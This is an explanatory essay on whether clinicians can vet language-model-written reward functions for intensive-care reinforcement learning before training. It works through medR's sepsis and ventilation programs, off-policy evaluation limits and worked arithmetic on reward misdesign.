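# Expert review of readable reward code before training: what clinicians and other specialists can and cannot judge

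## Reward code and why some of it must be judged before training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make a series of decisions. Whoever sets up the learning supplies a reward function, a rule that scores each step of behaviour, high for good steps and low for bad ones. During training, the program searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. Large language models can now write many reward functions for the same task, each as a short program, and somebody then has to choose one. Robotics researchers choose by testing them in a simulator. Nobody can test them on intensive-care patients, so one proposal is for a specialist in the field to read the reward functions before training and reject the bad ones. How well a specialist can do that from the code alone is an open question.

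### The basic terms, in one intensive-care example

Sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, is the usual test problem for reinforcement learning in medicine. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and must keep adjusting the doses of both. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set the problem up in a form that later studies still use. They divided the records of 19,275 patients into four-hour intervals. The *state* is the information the program has at the start of an interval, here 47 items such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. The *action* is the treatment for that interval. Fluids and vasopressors each have five levels, no dose and four ranges of the doses physicians gave, which makes 25 possible combinations. Training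 produces a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action for each state and might one day advise a doctor.

The *reward* in this set-up is zero at every interval except the last, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a patient's stay, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies the reward by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. The clinicians' guide *ABC’S of AI* explains that a factor near 1 favours long-run outcomes such as mortality, while a factor near 0 favours quick physiological improvement. In figures from Gottesman and colleagues, survival earns +100, death earns −100 and 21% of patients die, so the average reward before discounting is 58. Patients stay for 13 intervals on average, and a discount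 factor of 0.95 over that time multiplies the reward by about 0.51, so the physicians' own policy is worth about 30.

A reward given only at the end of treatment is easy to defend, but it is hard to learn from because it doesn't show which decisions helped. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses the simplest version, +1 for survival and −1 for death, and a patient may go through 20 treatment decisions before receiving either. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, such as one for improved blood pressure. Gottesman and colleagues warn that these short-term goals may not correlate with survival. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adds that policies are highly sensitive to how people design intermediate rewards and often behave inconsistently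 as a result.

### Reward functions written as programs

A reward function can be a neural network, which nobody can read, or it can be a piece of ordinary code. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, call the readable kind *reward code*: the state and the action appear as named variables, and the program works out a number from them. An invented example for sepsis might run:

```
def reward(mean_blood_pressure, vasopressor_level):
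    in_range = 1.0 if 70 < mean_blood_pressure < 80 else 0.0
    return in_range - 0.1 * vasopressor_level
```

Someone who has never programmed can probably follow this reward code. The policy earns a point for each interval in which blood pressure is between 70 and 80, and loses 0.1 points for each level of vasopressor. A doctor could object to the 70, the 80 or the 0.1.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for robotics tasks. GPT-4 was given the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and asked for a reward function in Python. Its first attempts were often mediocre and some did not run, so Eureka generated 16 candidates at a time and trained a policy on each in a fast simulator. It then scored the trained policies with a *fitness function*, a separate measure of success at the task. The best candidate went back into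 the prompt, along with a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 more. Five independent runs of five rounds each produced up to 400 candidates per task. The winning rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks.

Text2Reward trains a policy on the code in the simulator, shows a user a video of what the robot does, and has the language model rewrite the code based on the user's comments, rather than picking the top scorer from a batch. One instruction was for a four-legged robot to lie down, without specifying which way up. The user watched the result and specified the orientation, and the next version of the code produced it. The user in that experiment saw the video and a learning curve but none of the code.

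In both methods, people learn what a reward does by watching the behaviour it produces. Ma and colleagues found that in a few cases Eureka's rewards were negatively correlated with the human-written ones and still performed much better, which should worry anyone who hopes to skip this step. A reader who judged those programs by how closely they resembled a sensible human design might well have rejected them.

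But the method needs a fitness function. In *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization*, Tandon, Mishra and colleagues argue that for real systems a fitness function is as hard to write as the reward itself. Their tool for tuning computer systems uses a client's ranked list of requirements instead, but it still trains a policy on each of the ten candidates in every round.

### Why medicine cannot copy this

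Gottesman and colleagues note that if doctors could freely try a treatment policy, they could easily evaluate it by using it on many patients and averaging the outcomes. But nobody wants to experiment on patients without some evidence that the new policy may beat current practice. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* also gives safety and ethics as the reasons the field relies on *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data without trying any actions in the real world.

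*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MedGym, which includes simulated sepsis patients modeled on intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database. Unlike a robot simulator, which is based on physics, this simulation is based on what happened to past patients under the treatments their doctors chose. Its designers wanted a compact model for comparing algorithms and did not try to reproduce the full record. A reward that does well there has been tested against a model of patients, and that model is presumably least accurate where a new policy departs furthest from normal practice.

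The remaining option is to train a policy offline on each candidate reward and compare the policies. The training needs little computing power. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, trained their sepsis policies with a tiny network of two hidden layers of 32 units. The difficulty is deciding which of the trained policies is best.

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates from recorded data how a different policy would have performed. The common approach weights each recorded patient by how likely the new policy was to choose the treatments the patient received. The weight is a product over all the intervals, so if the new policy always picks a single treatment in each situation, a patient counts only when the doctors gave exactly that treatment at every interval. With 25 options and up to 20 intervals, hardly any patients count. Gottesman and colleagues tried four such estimators on their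 sepsis data. The unweighted versions gave estimates spread over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible returns of −100 to +100. A steadier version gave fairly similar median values for the learned policy, the physicians' policy, a policy that treats at random and a policy that never treats anyone.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains how a policy of never treating critical patients could even be rated best. Most of the negative rewards are in the records of patients who died. Doctors almost never withheld treatment from those patients, so their records get weights close to zero when a no-treatment policy is evaluated, and their deaths barely affect the estimate.

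Comparing *rewards* in this way is also difficult because a policy's value always depends on the reward used to calculate it. If each policy is valued by the reward it trained on, the values are in different units, and a reward that gives higher scores makes its policy look better. Using one shared reward for all the policies avoids this, but someone must choose that reward first. Xu and colleagues used a shared reward, an extra one from another language model, DeepSeek-R1. Tan and colleagues compared policies on recovery outcomes such as days free of organ support, which avoids the problem of units but still relies on the records.

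A bad policy also doesn't prove that the reward was bad. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, even though the reward was survival, which no clinician would have rejected. The problem came from the data. The sickest patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway, with no comparable untreated patients to learn from, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which was untried in these patients, above aggressive treatment, which had a poor record. In another test, they kept the reward and patients the same and changed only the random starting point of the step that sorts patients into 100 groups. The recommended treatments matched those of the original run only 26% of the time. Anyone who trained a policy on each of 20 candidate rewards would therefore get 20 different policies and could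 not tell how much of the difference came from the rewards.

Recent clinical papers still face this problem. *ABC'S of AI* discusses OVISS, a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients in which a learned rule for starting vasopressin was projected to clearly reduce mortality (odds ratio 0.81), but this reduction was an estimate, not an observed result. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* acknowledges that offline learning cannot replace prospective trials. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* explains that this is because the records show only what clinicians chose, not what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

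So there is a case for examining the reward itself, before the data and the learning algorithm get mixed up with it.

### medR: twenty candidate rewards for one disease

Xu and colleagues' pipeline, medR, produces the kind of material that such a reader would review. It covers sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. The sepsis version uses 46 recorded features from 7,501 patients, in one-hour steps, and the usual 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors.

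A language model first chooses the features the reward will use. It receives each feature's average, spread, share of missing values, and correlations with death and with treatment. Its instructions are to pick the seven most important features and give a one-sentence reason for each. They exclude fixed characteristics such as age, and features that merely stand in for a treatment, since a policy could raise or lower those directly. Because a language model's answers vary, medR repeats the prompt and keeps the features that appear in at least 60% of the answers. For sepsis, it kept six: lactate, base excess (a measure of acid balance), urine output, mean blood pressure, heart rate and the SOFA score, a standard rating of organ failure.

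The model then writes 20 reward functions in parallel, all to one template. The prompt fixes the overall equation and leaves the model to invent the mathematics inside it. In slightly simplified notation the reward for one step is

R = γ Φ(s′, t+1) − Φ(s, t) − λ C(a)

where s is the patient's state now, s′ the state one step later, a the treatment, t the time since the start and γ the discount factor, here 0.99. Φ is a *potential function*, a score of how good a state is. In medR it measures the patient's health:

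Φ(s, t) = δ(t) · Σ w · S(v) · U(Δt)

with the sum running over the selected features.

S gives the value v of one feature a score between 0 and 1. Features that can be too high or too low get a bell curve. In the sepsis program that Xu and colleagues print, the curve for mean blood pressure peaks at 75 mmHg. Lactate is harmful only when high, so it scores 1 up to 1.6 mmol/L and progressively less above that. The weight w sets how much each feature matters.

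U accounts for the age of a measurement. A normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is poor evidence that the patient is stable now, and a program working from old records cannot order a new test. U therefore falls as Δt, the hours since the last real measurement, increases. With the six-hour constant in the printed sepsis program, a 12-hour-old reading has a U of about 0.14.

The factor δ(t) shrinks the whole health score as the stay goes on. In the same program, it halves the score every 48 hours, so an improvement in the first hour counts about four times as much as the same improvement four days later. Xu and colleagues added this factor to discourage needlessly long stays.

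C is a penalty for treatment that rises with the dose, so the milder of two treatments with the same effect earns a higher reward. λ sets how heavily this penalty counts against health gained.

The equation rewards the *change* in health from one step to the next. Ignoring treatment cost, a rise in the health score from 0.4 to 0.6 earns a reward of 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.194. If the score then stays at 0.6, the next reward is −0.006, which is close to zero. A treatment cost of 0.1 would reduce the first reward to 0.094. Xu and colleagues chose this form over rules that reward every interval with blood pressure in range, like the one in the invented program above. They expect such rules to encourage a policy to raise blood pressure for its own sake.

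Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding a difference of this kind, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to an existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged. A designer who adds a badly chosen potential to a survival reward may therefore slow the learning but does not change its goal. The theorem does not protect medR in this way, because medR has no survival reward to add the potential to. Xu and colleagues deliberately keep mortality out of the reward because they consider survival in intensive care too noisy a signal to learn from, and they use it afterwards to check the candidates. The potential and the treatment cost therefore define the goal, so if the language model centres the blood-pressure curve on the wrong value, training will steer the policy toward that value.

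In medR, clinicians look over the list of features near the start. The system then generates 20 candidate programs, scores them automatically on past data, and selects from them before policy training. Expert review of the code would come after the 20 programs exist and before anyone trains a policy on one of them. A correction then takes almost no work, since it may mean changing a single number in a file. The printed sepsis program is nearly 230 lines long, so reading 20 like it would take a fair amount of time. The reviewer also has no fitness score from a simulator and no video of the resulting behaviour, which the users of Text2Reward had.

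When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from human-written rewards, the results improved even where those rewards were poor. They suggest that human designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at building a reward from them. This is only a hypothesis, and the designers were reinforcement learning researchers working on robots. If clinicians are similar, a reviewer should be quicker to spot a missing measurement or an absurd threshold than a set of reasonable terms that together reward something nobody wanted.

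## What the reviewer is asked to decide

A doctor who is handed one of medR's 20 programs and asked "is this reward good?" could be answering any of four questions:

1. Does each line state sound medical knowledge?
2. If someone adds up the rewards over complete patient stays, do the stays come out in the order the doctor would put them in?
3. Is the behaviour that earns the highest possible return acceptable?
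4. Will a particular algorithm learn that behaviour from the data at hand?

A doctor can judge single lines of the reward code by reading them. Ranking whole hospital stays by their total reward requires arithmetic, finding the behaviour that earns the most reward requires a search, and knowing what an algorithm will learn requires a training run.

### Sound lines, bad totals

The invented sepsis program from earlier rewards blood pressure in range and penalizes vasopressor use, and it is small enough to check by hand. Both lines are defensible, since low blood pressure reduces blood flow to the organs and vasopressors have side effects.

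Suppose one patient stays in range without vasopressors and leaves the unit after 5 intervals, while another stays in range on vasopressor level 2 for 20 intervals and then dies. Without discounting, the first patient's return is 5 and the second's is 16. With a discount factor of 0.95, the returns are 4.5 and 10.3, so the patient who dies still has a much higher return.

A careful reader would probably notice that the program has no line about death. One fix is to add 15 points for survival and subtract 15 for death, the values used in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026). The patient who died now gets 1 and the patient who recovered quickly gets 20, but a patient who spends the same 20 intervals on vasopressors and survives gets 31. The program still scores a long stay on vasopressors above a short stay without them, even though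 every line is sound.

This reward gives 0.9 points for each extra interval in range on level 1, and nothing more once the patient has gone home. If the doses can delay recovery without endangering the patient's life, the highest-scoring policy delays it. Xu and colleagues think something similar happens with rewards that simply add step-by-step bonuses to a survival reward. These rewards tracked survival well but scored badly on efficiency, and the researchers took this as a sign that a policy could collect bonuses by keeping patients stable without improving their condition.

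The sepsis reward in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics* has a subtler problem, which is that it can give more points to a patient who had a worse illness. Rising lactate is a bad sign in sepsis, so one term, −2 × tanh(change in lactate), subtracts points for a rise and adds them for a fall. The tanh function flattens out for large changes, which limits the term to 2 points per step and keeps it from outweighing survival. Both choices are sensible, but they can misrank two survivors with identical SOFA scores. If one patient's lactate stays at 2 mmol/L throughout, this term adds nothing. If the other's jumps from 2 to 6 in one step, then falls by 1 in each of the next four, the jump subtracts 2.0 points and the falls add about 6.1, so the second patient finishes 4.1 points ahead.

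A reader would have to try numbers in the formula to notice this. It may also do no harm. A reward can rank some stays in the wrong order and still have an acceptable best policy, and it is doubtful that any choice of doses could make lactate spike and then drift down on demand.

A reward can also put outcomes in the right order but get the gaps between them wrong. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example in which a completed car trip scores 10, a car that stays parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. Everyone would agree with that order. But a policy can lead to different outcomes with different probabilities, so its average return also depends on the gaps. A policy that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% has an average return of 4, which is better than staying parked, yet no reasonable owner would accept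 it. A sepsis reward could have the same flaw even if it correctly places recovery above a slow stay and a slow stay above death.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied both kinds of check to rewards for self-driving cars published in respected venues. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions described in enough detail to calculate returns, seven gave the crash the higher return, though one of the nine was for a racing game, where this matters less. The other two passed that test but failed on risk. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would get a higher return by driving than by staying parked. These problems can be found with arithmetic, without training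 a policy, so a reviewer of clinical rewards could do something similar with patient stays.

The best behaviour under a reward also depends on surroundings that the code may not describe. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a simulated creature on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was to keep the creature fed as much of the time as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. One participant's reward worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners. When they were in opposite corners, the best policy under the same reward quenched the creature's thirst but left it hungry. By analogy, a doctor's approval of a reward for one hospital may not apply to another with different patients.

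### Whether an algorithm will learn the behaviour

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline algorithms on plainly wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random, or the true reward with its sign flipped. On many benchmark datasets, mostly from simulated robots, the policies still performed well, and some beat policies trained on the true reward.

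Li and colleagues attribute this to the pessimism of offline algorithms, which assign lower value to actions that lead to situations missing from the records. The policy therefore stays close to what the records contain, which is already decent behaviour if competent people produced them. Li and colleagues name healthcare as a field where the data may help in this way. They also warn that the data can favour the wrong behaviour, and then even the right reward produces it. The sepsis policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients look like an example.

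How well a reward works also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. In the food-and-water task, Booth and colleagues found a reward that scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. They also ranked 5,196 rewards by the results of training with a discount factor of 0.99, then again with 0.8, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). In medicine, *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* reports that the timing of treatment decisions, the degree of personalisation and the choice between online and offline learning materially change the conclusions about a policy.

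A clinician has no special knowledge of any of this and should leave it to the engineers. A good policy doesn't show that the reward behind it is right.

Xu and colleagues call human oversight essential before any clinical use, but "oversight" could refer to any of the four questions. In medR, clinicians checked the feature list, which covers part of what a reviewer would ask about single lines, but not totals or behaviour.

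### The case for expert review, premise by premise

The argument for review is roughly that people can read the code, that a reader who understands it can foresee what it favours, and that experts know which harms matter, so expert review removes bad candidates. Each of the three premises is partly true, but each is open to a serious objection.

People can read a single line of the code, but they may not be able to follow all 230 lines as a program, and the code may be more complicated than it needs to be. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) converted reward functions learned from human feedback into simpler equivalents and displayed them as pictures. The simplified versions were often much easier to understand. Simplifying reward code might also help reviewers, but someone would have to show that it does.

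This premise would be easy to test. Researchers could give clinicians a program and one hour of a patient's data, and ask whether the reward for that hour is positive or negative. They could also show clinicians two programs that look different and ask whether they are equivalent.

**The review assumes that a reader who understands the code can foresee what it favours.** This premise is the most likely to fail, because rewards accumulate and people tend to read them as grades for the present moment. One participant in the food-and-water study gave the creature −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. These numbers are nearly reasonable as grades, but when they are used as a reward, the best policy is to drink water forever, collecting 0.3 at every step without ever looking for food. Most participants graded states in this way. In the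 experiment by Muslimani and colleagues, people who chose between two rewards by reading alone picked the better one only 65% of the time.

Those participants knew reinforcement learning and were working on a toy problem. Clinicians know much less about returns but much more about what happens to patients, so they may do better or worse than those participants did. A useful experiment would show clinicians only the code of programs whose best policy is already known from a simulator, and ask them to predict what that policy does.

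A partial reply to the objection is that a reader can reject a program after noticing one bad consequence, without having to foresee everything the program favours.

**Experts know which harms matter.** *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a trial of 546C88, a drug for severe sepsis. In the treated group, significantly more patients were out of shock after 72 hours, but more patients also died. Code that rewarded getting patients out of shock within 72 hours would have looked very good.

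Intensive insulin treatment, which keeps blood sugar within tight limits, is a better example because so many doctors believed in it. Treggiari, Karir and colleagues (2008), in *Intensive insulin therapy and mortality in critically ill patients*, wrote that hospitals around the world had adopted it, although only one randomised trial, mostly of patients recovering from heart surgery, had shown a clear benefit. A large trial across many hospitals then found that it raised mortality, according to *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials*. *Trials in adult critical care that show increased mortality* lists ten randomised trials in which the new treatment significantly increased deaths, including trials of intensive insulin, 546C88 and deliberately raising oxygen delivery. Before the large insulin trial, many clinicians would presumably have approved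 a line of reward code that favoured keeping blood sugar within tight limits.

Blood sugar and shock are *surrogate* outcomes, meaning measurements that stand in for what patients care about. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* suggests asking whether a patient would still accept a treatment with harms and burdens if the outcome were the only thing that improved. If not, the outcome is a surrogate. By that test, all six features medR selected for sepsis are surrogates. A doctor who approves the program is vouching that patients will do better when these readings improve.

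In some areas experts haven't agreed on the right values either. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) built rewards for ventilating covid-19 patients. They found no consensus on the best values for the two ventilator settings their system would control, and no well-defined target for the usual measure of oxygenation. They mostly rewarded changes in the measurements rather than reaching targets. A reviewer who removed a threshold in such a case might only be replacing one opinion with another.

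The objection is strong, but it applies to medical knowledge in general. A language model that learned medicine from the same literature would have approved the same line about blood sugar. To estimate how much the objection matters for review, it would help to know how often clinicians agree when they judge the same programs independently, and how often the readings they approve have changed along with mortality in trials.

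Even if all the premises held, review would lower the proportion of bad candidates only if reviewers rejected bad programs at a higher rate than good ones. There is a real risk that they would reject both equally often when effective code is unfamiliar, as some of Eureka's is.

### Rejecting, ranking and editing

How much a reviewer needs to know also depends on what they are allowed to do. The simplest power is a veto, which lets the reviewer reject a program or let it through. One convincing fault is enough to reject a program, and a mistaken rejection does little harm because the language model can write another candidate.

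Ranking the programs from best to worst is much harder. Two programs may contain the same sensible terms and differ only in their weights, and often nobody knows which weights are right. Roggeveen and colleagues trained policies with six different balances between short-term goals and final outcomes, then evaluated each policy under the other five. Of the 17,182 policies that had looked good, 44% were suboptimal when the balance changed. So the weights matter a great deal, but reading them gives a reviewer little basis for preferring one set to another.

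It is probably better to have the expert rank patient stays. In the method proposed by Muslimani and colleagues, the domain expert ranks a set of examples, and a computer counts the pairs that each candidate reward places in the same order. The score runs from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement. The four items in their driving example (the successful trip, the parked car, the crash, and the policy that crashes 10% of the time) form six pairs. The reward misorders only one pair, by placing the risky policy above the parked car, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

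In the food-and-water task, 12 examples gave nearly the same scores as 1,200, and a busy doctor could review 12. The examples have to be varied, because a set drawn from one narrow range of behaviour can miss a fault elsewhere. A respectable-sounding score can also hide a serious fault. The reward that scored 0.67 made only one mistake, but that mistake was to rate a car that crashes on every tenth trip as acceptable.

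Tan and colleagues go further and learn the reward from comparisons of this kind. They treat any written reward function as an imperfect observation of the real objective. On that view, the doctor's preferences between patients are better evidence of the objective than code that attempts to summarise them.

Editing gives the reviewer the most power and carries the most risk. Suppose a doctor reads the original two-line sepsis program, decides that the 0.1 penalty for vasopressors is too lenient, and raises it to 0.3. The highest dose, level 4, now incurs a penalty of 1.2 points per interval and can earn at most 1. If a patient needs that dose to stay in range, giving it scores −0.2 and giving nothing scores 0. The edit was meant to discourage unnecessary treatment, but it gives a higher score for withholding treatment from the patients who need it most.

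All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their driving rewards had adjusted them by trial and error. Those teams could watch what the car did after each change, but a clinician who edits a reward before training can't see how the edit changes behavior. Somebody should therefore treat the edited program as a new candidate and review it again from the start.

### The veto as a screening test

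A veto can be judged like a medical screening test, with flawed rewards in place of disease. *Sensitivity* is the share of flawed candidates the reviewer rejects, and *specificity* is the share of sound candidates the reviewer lets through.

In a hypothetical set of 20 candidates, 10 are sound and 10 are flawed. Six of the flawed ones have a fault that an expert could see in the code, and the other four have a fault that shows up only in the totals or the resulting behaviour.

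| | Before review | Rejected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible flaw | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Hidden flaw | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Sound | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The reviewer catches 6 of the 10 flawed programs (60% sensitivity) and passes 8 of the 10 sound ones (80% specificity). The share of flawed programs falls from 10 in 20 before review to 4 in 12 among those that pass, or from a half to a third. That improvement is worth a few hours of reading.

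But three of the four flawed programs that remain have hidden flaws. If someone picked a candidate at random, the chance of getting a visible flaw would fall from 30% to about 8%, while the chance of getting a hidden flaw would rise from 20% to 25%. The reviewer did remove one program with a hidden flaw, but the chance still rises because review removed 40% of all the candidates and only 25% of those with hidden flaws. If users trust the remaining programs more because a doctor has approved them, that extra trust is least justified for hidden flaws, which are now the greater danger.

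The results also depend on how many candidates are flawed. Suppose only 2 of the 20 were flawed and the reviewer had the same sensitivity and specificity. On average, the reviewer would reject 1.2 flawed programs and 3.6 sound ones, so three out of four rejections would be mistakes. That is tolerable when replacements are easy to generate, but the rejections would be poor evidence that the language model writes bad rewards.

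To measure reviewers' real sensitivity, researchers would first have to define what counts as flawed. A reviewer might catch nearly every line that contradicts medical knowledge and still miss most programs whose best policy is harmful, so a single "accuracy" figure would hide the difference. Researchers would also need programs with known faults. Planting errors is easy, but people are likely to plant the kinds of errors that other people can see. To find the hidden ones, researchers would have to work out the best policy for each candidate program in a simulator, and errors in how the simulator models patients would carry over into the results.

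A stricter reviewer who rejected every questionable threshold would catch the last of the visible flaws, but would also reject a few more sound programs. Most hidden flaws would still get through, because no individual line in those programs looks questionable. A second filter would help with hidden flaws only if it caught some that the reviewer misses.

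## Errors that an expert can see in the code

A doctor who can reject a program will usually do so because of a particular line. At least five kinds of error come from a single wrong or missing line, and a careful reader with the right training could catch any of them.

A reward term can favor a change in the wrong direction. Dialysis patients often arrive with too much potassium in their blood, so a program might always score lower potassium as better. Lowering it helps at first, but low potassium also causes dangerous heart rhythms, so a kidney specialist would want a score that peaks in the normal range.

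A term can also set the wrong target range, sometimes only because of the units. A blood sugar target of 5 is healthy in millimoles per litre, the unit British hospitals use, but would be deadly in the milligrams per decilitre used in American hospitals.

Reward code can omit a harm entirely. Intravenous fluid raises blood pressure but can also build up in the lungs, and a program that reads only blood pressure and urine output misses that harm. An omission is harder to spot than an error in a written line because the reviewer has to think of the harm without any code to prompt them.

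Some variables measure the treatment instead of the patient. For example, the circulation component of the SOFA score for organ failure gives up to 4 points, and the higher scores depend on the dose of vasopressors. A patient on a high dose of noradrenaline gets 4. If the staff stop the drug and the patient's blood pressure collapses, the score falls to 1, which counts as an improvement. medR's instructions exclude such variables, but SOFA is on the final list for all three of medR's diseases. SOFA is so familiar that people may no longer think about what goes into it.

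Finally, a target can be based on readings from sick patients. medR gives the language model the average, median and quartiles of each reading among the recorded patients, and prompts it to combine them with clinical knowledge to define a healthy range. Its program for dialysis sets the target for creatinine, a waste product that failing kidneys leave in the blood, at the patients' median, even though the median patient in intensive care is not healthy.

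### medR's ventilation program

Xu and colleagues print one of their reward programs for mechanical ventilation, where a machine pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. The task uses the records of 2,168 patients. Every hour, the policy sets the size of each breath (*tidal volume*), the share of oxygen in the air, and the pressure the machine keeps in the lungs between breaths (*PEEP*).

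The program scores seven readings. It rescales each one so that the lowest value in the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then applies either a bell curve or a steady decay. For carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood, or PaCO2, the score is

S = exp(−x / 0.25), where x = (PaCO2 − 16.9) / (157.8 − 16.9)

The scores below are hand calculations from the printed formulas. The printed program won't run because it calls a rescaling function that it never defines, but its comments make clear what the function should do.

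| Reading | Comment in the program | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| PaCO2 (mmHg) | normal 35–45, lower better | 16.9 → 1.00; 40 → 0.52; 60 → 0.29 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | normal above 95, higher better | 100 → 1.00; 95 → 0.85; 80 → 0.51 |
| Blood pH | normal 7.35–7.45 | 7.40 → 1.00; 7.35 → 0.61; 7.20 → 0.00 |
| Sedation scale (RASS) | target around −2 | −2 → 1.00; −1 → 0.08; 0 → 0.00 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | normal below 2, lower better | 0.2 → 1.00; 1 → 0.87; 4 → 0.53 |
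| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | normal 65–105 | 80 → 1.00; 65 → 0.75; 105 → 0.46 |
| SOFA score | lower better | 0 → 1.00; 5 → 0.48; 10 → 0.23 |

The health score is a weighted average of the seven terms. The sedation scale has a weight of 0.8 and the others have a weight of 1, so the weights add up to 6.8. If the measurement is fresh, a term that rises from 0 to 1 therefore adds about 0.15 to the health score, or 0.12 for sedation.

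The comment on PaCO2 contradicts itself. It gives a normal range, which implies that a reading can be too low, and then adds that lower is better. The code follows the second part, so a normal reading of 40 mmHg gets about half the maximum score, and 16.9 mmHg, the lowest value in the records, gets the full score.

A clinician should object to this. Getting PaCO2 that low takes very forceful ventilation, which can injure the lungs, and low carbon dioxide also narrows the blood vessels that supply the brain. When a patient's lungs are badly damaged, doctors often use small breaths and accept a PaCO2 above normal. Lactate has the same kind of formula, but a very low lactate does no harm.

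The scale also depends on the most extreme patient. If the next batch of records included a patient with a PaCO2 of 10, the score for a normal 40 would fall from 0.52 to 0.44, even though no medical judgment had changed.

### How much the carbon dioxide error matters

How much harm this error does depends on the pH term. Carbon dioxide makes blood more acidic and bicarbonate makes it less acidic, and the standard Henderson–Hasselbalch equation relates the three:

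pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × PaCO2))

In the table below, the first patient has a normal bicarbonate of 24 mmol/L. The second has only 12 mmol/L because of *metabolic acidosis*, in which the body uses up bicarbonate to neutralise excess acid. For simplicity, bicarbonate stays fixed as PaCO2 changes.

| Bicarbonate | PaCO2 | pH | PaCO2 score | pH score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 40 | 7.40 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
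| 24 | 30 | 7.53 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 40 | 7.10 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 26 | 7.29 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 20 | 7.40 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.92 |

For the first patient, the pH term almost cancels the error. Lowering PaCO2 from 40 to 30 mmHg gains 0.17 on the term with the error but loses 0.96 on the pH term. The two terms together are highest at a PaCO2 within half a mmHg of 40.

For the second patient, both terms reward a lower PaCO2. Some lowering is right, because people with acidosis breathe harder to get rid of carbon dioxide. Winters' formula, a common bedside rule, predicts a PaCO2 of about 26 for this patient. But the sum of the two terms more than doubles as PaCO2 falls from 26 to 20, so the program rewards using the ventilator to lower PaCO2 well below the level the body would reach by itself.

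The obvious repair is to replace the decay with a bell curve centred on 40. If the clinician gives it a width of 5, half the normal range, as the program does for pH, the reward is right for the first patient but wrong for the second. For the second patient, a PaCO2 of 26 gets a sum of only 0.10, while leaving it at 40, with a dangerously low pH of 7.10, gets 1.00. The original line was wrong for most patients, but it happened to favour the lower PaCO2 that this one needed. A doctor can see the error in a few seconds, but working out its effect takes a different calculation for each kind of patient.

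### Oxygen, sedation and treatment costs

"Higher better" is also too simple for oxygen saturation. A patient with a saturation of 100% may have far more oxygen in the blood than they need, and the reading won't show the excess. In some people with chronic lung disease, extra oxygen causes carbon dioxide to build up, so doctors commonly aim for 88–92%. This program scores 90% at 0.72 and 98% at 0.94. It can't make an exception for those patients because it never receives their diagnosis.

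A lung specialist might therefore worry that the policy will give too much oxygen, but the treatment penalty makes that unlikely. Raising the oxygen setting by one level incurs a penalty of about 0.056 every hour, while going from 95% to 100% saturation produces a single gain of only 0.023 in the health score.

The more serious risk is too little oxygen. Raising a patient's saturation from 80%, which is an emergency, to 95% adds at most 0.049, still less than the penalty for one hour at the higher setting. On these two terms alone, leaving the patient at 80% earns the higher reward. This is partly because the saturation scale runs from 0 to 100, although nearly all living patients are in the top fifth, so a drop to 80% removes only half the score.

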